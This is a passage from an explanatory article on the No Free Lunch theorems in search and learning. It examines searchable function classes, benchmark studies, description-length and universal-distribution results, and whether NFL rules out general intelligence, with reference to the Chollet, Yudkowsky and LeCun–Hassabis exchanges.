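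Wallace objects that the usual moves in such problems can change the value by an amount with no fixed upper bound, and that a bound would not show how common the smaller changes are. Jiang and Chen get their bound by assuming a longest possible link. Under that assumption, their result covers every function in the class, while Wallace's conditions concern averages over all points with the same value.

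A better chance of improvement does not always mean faster progress, because a neighbour may be only slightly better. Wallace compares picking random points with moving to random neighbours in a model with 200 equally common values, where neighbours differ by at most 5. From a value of 30, a random point lowers the value by 2.32 on average and a random neighbour by 1.36, counting failures as zero. Close to the minimum, a random neighbour gives the larger average improvement. The fastest method is to pick random points until the value is about 20 and then move from neighbour to neighbour, which takes about 22 evaluations compared with 200 for random picks alone.

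The subthreshold-seeker makes the same kind of switch. In the 2024 experiments, the best value at which to switch fell as the target came closer to the minimum. This fits Jiang and Chen's finding that the seeker with the lowest threshold found the minimum soonest.

Wallace's evaluation counts come from a model that assumes every point has improving neighbours at the average rate for its value, so the search never gets stuck in a local minimum. The theorem about reaching the minimum needs this assumption, although real searches often get stuck. The theorem about a single step does not need the assumption.

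### A benchmark study from 2026

Sroka studied benchmarks, the sets of test functions on which researchers compare algorithms. The study compares 24 searches, each evaluating the same four points in a different fixed order, on all 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each point. Every order needs the same total of 30 evaluations to reach the minima, as NFL requires. Sroka then replaced the functions with sums and differences of one another, and reports that the new benchmarks are no longer closed under permutation and that the rankings of the search orders change.

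The listed formulas do not support this. One of the new functions is (1, 1, 0, 0) minus (0, 1, 0, 0), which equals (1, 0, 0, 0), the function it replaces. Most of the others also equal the functions they replace. Sroka reports that searching in the order 1, 3, 4, 2 finds the minimum of one such sum in three evaluations but needs four for the original function, although the two functions are identical. Adding the evaluations for the sum's two parts, one and two, gives three. The new scores therefore appear to come from adding and subtracting old scores, not from running the searches on the new functions.

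A statistical test comparing average scores on the original and altered benchmarks found a very large difference ($p \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}$). It did not compare the search orders with each other. One benchmark can be harder than another for every search without contradicting NFL.

Sroka also sampled functions of larger sizes and gave each search order four evaluations. At the largest size, the sample had three functions and three orders, and the gaps between the best and worst order ranged from 6.3% to 19.4%. Two of the three types of function are defined only by how many points have each value: one type has about as many zeros as ones, and the other has at least 91% of one value. The set of all functions of either type is closed, so the gaps there must be due to chance in the sampling. The third type, functions whose value depends only on the number of ones in the input, does not form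 a closed set. Some orders could be better on that set, but a single function at the largest size cannot establish which.

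## What the results mean for claims about general optimizers and intelligence, 2001 to 2026

In the 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human level. One of Chollet's reasons was that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", which "we know for a fact" from the NFL theorem (quoted on the news site Mind Matters, 2018). The theorem is about search programs, so a conclusion about intelligence requires several further assumptions.

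### From the theorem to general intelligence

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving algorithm does better than chance.
2. Intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm.
3. A general intelligence would have to do better than chance on average over all possible problems.
4. So general intelligence is impossible.

Chollet states the first two premises but not the third. In the longer extract from his essay reprinted in the blog post *Wisdom Of The Week* (2017), he concludes that intelligence "can only be understood with respect to a specific problem". Replacing "intelligence" with "optimizer" gives the older claim that no general-purpose optimizer can exist.

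The first premise is true of black-box search on a fixed finite space. McDermott points out that the restriction to one space matters. If a program is good at planning routes, NFL implies nothing about how well it will fit formulas to data, because the two tasks have different search spaces. Even on a single space, one program could beat random search on both routing and logic problems. Its losses would fall on rearranged functions of neither kind, which nobody wants to optimize.

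The second premise is somewhat weak. A person who plans a route from a map isn't doing black-box search, because the map gives information about routes nobody has tried. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that using a map is a form of specialization, but it is a very mild form.

The third premise is the weak point. Streeter (2003) proves in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result...* that NFL holds only if the values seen so far never make one unvisited point more promising than another. Suppose a search has sampled 1,000 points from each of two regions, and the values average 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. Under NFL, one must treat the gap as a coincidence and have no preference for searching either region next. Lockett (2012) remarks in the dissertation *General-Purpose Optimization Through Information Maximization* that the world would be "utterly unpredictable"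 if all real problems were like this. An average over all possible functions therefore doesn't represent the problems people face.

Work on searchable functions makes this reply more concrete. Streeter cites Christensen and Oppacher's submedian-seeker as an algorithm that beats random search when nearby points tend to have similar values. Jiang and Chen's guarantee for functions with bounded jumps applies to both delivery tours and ways of dividing up numbers. An algorithm can therefore suit a property that many unrelated problems share, rather than only "a specific problem". However, these results don't show that a powerful general optimizer exists, and the speed-ups Jiang and Chen measured were modest.

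### Searching and learning

A separate NFL theorem covers supervised learning, in which a program receives a fixed set of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new ones. Unlike an optimizer, the program does not choose which points to examine or search for a low value. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner's accuracy on unseen examples averages 50% over all possible ways of assigning two labels. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) review this result in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*.

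Suppose there are eight inputs and the learner has seen the labels of six. The other two have four possible labellings. Whatever the learner predicts, both predictions are right under one labelling, exactly one is right under two others, and neither is right under the last. On average, one of the two predictions is right.

Learning a function and searching it can differ greatly in difficulty. If a function is high at all but one of a million points, a learner that always predicts "high" makes at most one mistake, but a search for the low point needs about 500,000 evaluations on average. Results about searchable functions therefore don't show that a learner will predict well, nor do good predictions guarantee a fast search.

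People who discuss intelligence often have the learning theorem in mind. AISafety.info, a site that introduces AI safety to newcomers, describes NFL in terms of predicting sequences and reports that some people use it to dismiss worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The site responds with the same argument used for search, that the theorem holds only over the entire set of theoretically possible sequences.

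### Does an advantage need a justification?

Wolpert agrees that nobody should read the theorems as a description of the real world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), the important point is what one must assume before preferring one algorithm to another. Let $P(f)$ be the probability of meeting the function $f$, and let $c_A(f)$ be the cost of running algorithm $A$ on it. The expected cost is

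$$\sum_f P(f)\,c_A(f).$$

The first factor depends only on the world and the second only on the algorithm, so performance depends on how well the two match. In the earlier three-point example, the order $a, b, c$ beat random search only because the distribution ruled out a minimum at $c$.

Wolpert and Macready had already said that one must argue for a particular distribution of problems. Wolpert adds a proof that all searches perform equally when averaged over all possible distributions $P$, so saying that real problems are unevenly distributed is not enough to justify favoring one search over another.

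Wolpert applies the same reasoning to cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several learning methods on held-out data and choosing the best. Averaged over all possible functions, cross-validation and anti-cross-validation, which chooses the worst method, do equally well on unseen data. No scientist would choose anti-cross-validation, yet Wolpert says that nobody has managed to formalize the assumption that justifies cross-validation.

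McDermott replies that an algorithm "will perform as well as it performs", regardless of what its user knows or can state. Researchers keep and vary the algorithms that seem to work and abandon the rest. After decades of this, generic methods such as hill climbing may already fit the problems people care about, although nobody has defined that set of problems. McDermott thinks it unlikely that any one algorithm beats random search on all real-world problems, but finds nothing in the NFL theorems that rules it out.

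The two positions are largely compatible. McDermott is right that an algorithm can work without a theory of why it works. Wolpert asks whether past success gives a reason to expect more of it. Even if Professor Smith's algorithms have always beaten Professor Jones's, the pattern now reverses in as many possible universes as it continues in, when those universes are weighted by the size of the wins.

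McDermott answers with the anthropic principle, the idea that observers can only find themselves in a universe that allows observers to exist. Evolution works by small changes to organisms that already survive, so it could not have produced anyone in a world without exploitable structure. This explains well why there has been structure so far. It gives less assurance that the structure will last, since a universe could produce observers and then lose its regularity. It also doesn't identify which algorithm suits a new engineering problem. In practice, though, anyone who plans an experiment already assumes that the world will stay regular, and a user of hill climbing needs to assume only a little more.

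### How rare are favourable functions?

Montañez asked how many functions suit a given search algorithm. Each function marks every point in the search space as a target or not. A function is favourable by $b$ bits if the algorithm's chance of hitting a target per evaluation is $2^b$ times that of picking points at random, with repeats allowed. For $b \ge 2$ and spaces of at least 19 points, at most a fraction $2^{-b}$ of all functions are favourable by $b$ bits or more. For example, at most a quarter of functions can give an algorithm at least a fourfold advantage.

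The proof suggests that this result is less damaging to general optimizers than it sounds. No chance of success can exceed 1, so a fourfold advantage is possible only if random picks succeed at most a quarter of the time, which means that targets make up at most a quarter of the space. Few functions satisfy this, because in a typical function about half of all points are targets. With 20 points, only 21,700 of the 1,048,576 possible functions (about 2%) have five targets or fewer.

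Large advantages are therefore rare mainly because random picks do so well on a typical function. People usually turn to search algorithms when good solutions are scarce, and those problems are already among the rare ones where random picks do badly. Montañez warns that the bound does not give the probability that an algorithm will help on a problem where random picks are known to do badly, and leaves that as an open question.

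### Short descriptions

Real objective functions are also rare in that programmers can write them down. Streeter considers a search over 500-byte strings in which the objective function returns a four-byte value. A full table of its values would need about $2^{4005}$ bits, while an actual program that computes them might take tens of megabytes.

Streeter proves that NFL usually does not apply when the functions are limited by description length. There are at most $2^{k+1}-1$ programs of $k$ bits or fewer. If a function has a description that short but has more rearrangements than there are such programs, then some of its rearrangements have no short description, so the set of functions with short descriptions is not closed under permutation. On the eight-point ring, a function with four zeros and four ones has 70 rearrangements, but there are at most 63 programs of five bits or fewer. For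 inputs of 32 bytes and values of one byte, NFL could apply only if the limit were about $9\times10^{77}$ bits, which is near the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

Streeter acknowledges that this does not show that any algorithm beats random search. Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener had already shown, in their "almost no free lunch" theorem, that for every function on which an algorithm beats random search, there is another of similar complexity on which it does worse.

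McDermott's trap function shows how little extra description this can take. The original function counts the ones in a 20-bit string, so its minimum is the string of all zeros. The trap swaps the best and worst values, giving all zeros the value 20 and all ones the value 0, which takes about one more line of code. On the trap, a hill-descending search gets stuck at a string with a single one, because every neighbour is worse. A search that always moves to the worst neighbour reaches a string with 19 ones and finds the minimum next to it. The two searches do equally well on average over the two functions, even though this pair of functions is not closed under permutation.

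A limit on how much neighbouring values can differ excludes this trap, but a limit on description length does not. Neighbouring values differ by 1 in the original function, while some differ by 19 in the trap, so a class that allows jumps of at most 1 contains only the original. The trap would also hardly affect Christensen and Oppacher's score, since it changes only two of about a million values. The submedian-seeker does badly on functions that alternate between low and high values, and those functions also have short descriptions.

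One can make simple functions more probable instead of limiting description length. The universal distribution gives each function a probability proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$, where $K(f)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the probability, which is roughly the chance of producing the function by choosing each bit of a program with a coin flip.

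*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) proves that, under this distribution, some searches find the optimum sooner on average than others, but that the gain is limited. Needle-in-a-haystack functions help explain the limit. On a space of $N$ points, a program can give the needle's position in about $\log_2 N$ bits plus a fixed overhead, so each needle function has a probability of at least $c/N$ for some constant $c$ independent of $N$. Any search needs $(N+1)/2$ evaluations on average to find a randomly placed needle, so its overall average is at least $c(N+1)/2$. The constant may be small, so the bound allows a large speed-up, but average search time still grows in proportion to $N$.

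Everitt and colleagues cite Christensen and Oppacher twice, once among the few studies of when one algorithm can serve many functions and once as an example of scoring a search by a threshold. Neither Wolpert's chapter nor Montañez's paper cites the 2001 work. Wolpert replies that arguments from description length are consistent with NFL because they assume a particular distribution and derive an advantage from it. He is right, although a preference for simple functions is a much weaker assumption than a detailed model of a particular problem.

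In supervised learning, short descriptions help more. Goldblum and colleagues prove that a classifier can predict random labels noticeably better than guessing only if its own description is long compared with the data. This is because a short, accurate classifier and a list of corrections to its predictions would together form a compressed copy of the labels, and random labels don't compress. For a million random binary labels, a 10,000-bit classifier can reduce the space needed to store them by only about 1%. The researchers found that neural networks compressed the labels much more than chance would allow in most of the real datasets they tried.

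Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether different fields share this structure. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and used these to train networks designed for photographs. The networks still predicted well, though the tables had no spatial layout. The language model GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simpler number sequences, as did language models with random, untrained weights. The researchers conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many kinds of problem.

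### A test on binary problems

García-Martínez, Rodriguez and Lozano (2012), in *Arbitrary function optimisation with metaheuristics*, collected ten classes of problem whose solutions are strings of bits, including deceptive functions designed to mislead local search. They ran each of five algorithms on 1,000 randomly chosen problems, with a million evaluations per run. Tabu search, a local search that avoids undoing its recent moves, had the best average rank at 2.05. Random search came last at 4.77, where 5 is the worst possible.

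The researchers then scrambled the problems by giving each solution the value of a randomly assigned solution. Once they also stopped the algorithms from revisiting points, all five had practically the same rank throughout the run, as NFL predicts. On the unscrambled problems, the differences returned, and random search did not finish among the best in any of the ten classes.

From this they estimated the probability that NFL holds for real-world binary problems as $1.6\times10^{-11}$. After ten classes that did not favour random search, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/12 chance that the next one would. They reasoned that ten classes favouring random search would be needed to balance the first ten, so they raised 1/12 to the tenth power. But under Laplace's rule the chance rises after each such class, to 2/13, then 3/14 and so on, and the product is about $2.8\times10^{-6}$.

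Both figures depend on the ten classes being a fair sample of real problems, but these are the classes that researchers had chosen to publish on. Rejecting NFL on a particular set of equally weighted problems also doesn't require the estimate, since it is enough to find one rearrangement missing from the set. The rankings are more useful because they show that standard algorithms beat random search by a clear margin on problems that nobody had selected to suit any one of them.

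### General or universal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet within weeks in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He mainly argues that the real world is highly structured and that a system can do well across a very wide range of structured environments. Human brains outperform those of other primates even in environments natural selection never prepared them for. People can function on the Moon because learning from past experience still works there. They would fail in a universe whose future had no describable relation to its past, but this has no bearing on what AI can do in ours.

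MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and its use against AI "not a promising sign". Aaronson's paraphrase of NFL was that nothing beats brute-force search on random instances of an optimization problem. McDermott calls this inaccurate. Tour lengths in a random travelling salesman problem are still sums of distances, so the problem is far more orderly than a random function on the set of tours. The correction strengthens Aaronson's case, because NFL need not apply even to random instances of a real problem.

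Chollet also cited as evidence the AI systems of 2017, which were specialized in narrow tasks such as playing Go or classifying images. That evidence is now out of date. Goldblum and colleagues describe how transformers, a single type of neural network, came to be used for tasks that had each needed its own method.

The dispute returned in December 2025, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS and DeepMind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" but granted that NFL constrains any practical, finite system.

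This distinction applies to the third premise. NFL rules out a universal intelligence, which would do better than chance over all possible problems, but it permits a general intelligence, which would do well over a broad range of the problems that arise. In 2026 LeCun and co-authors proposed replacing the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* reports their objection that definitions claiming true generality conflict with NFL. The objection is sound for a definition that covers every possible problem, but not for one that covers the work people do, or even everything that physics allows them to encounter. Whether human abilities are broad enough to be called "general" is a separate question, which NFL cannot answer because it provides no measure of breadth.

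The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* considers NFL uninteresting for a similar reason: nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in all environments, "just in almost all/most". Taken literally, this understates NFL, because almost all possible functions are patternless and no search does much better than chance on those. The claim makes sense only for environments that might actually occur. The post then raises the possibility that a stronger theorem could show generalizing to be very hard even in those environments. Such a theorem would have to apply to structured environments, where the proof of NFL doesn't work.
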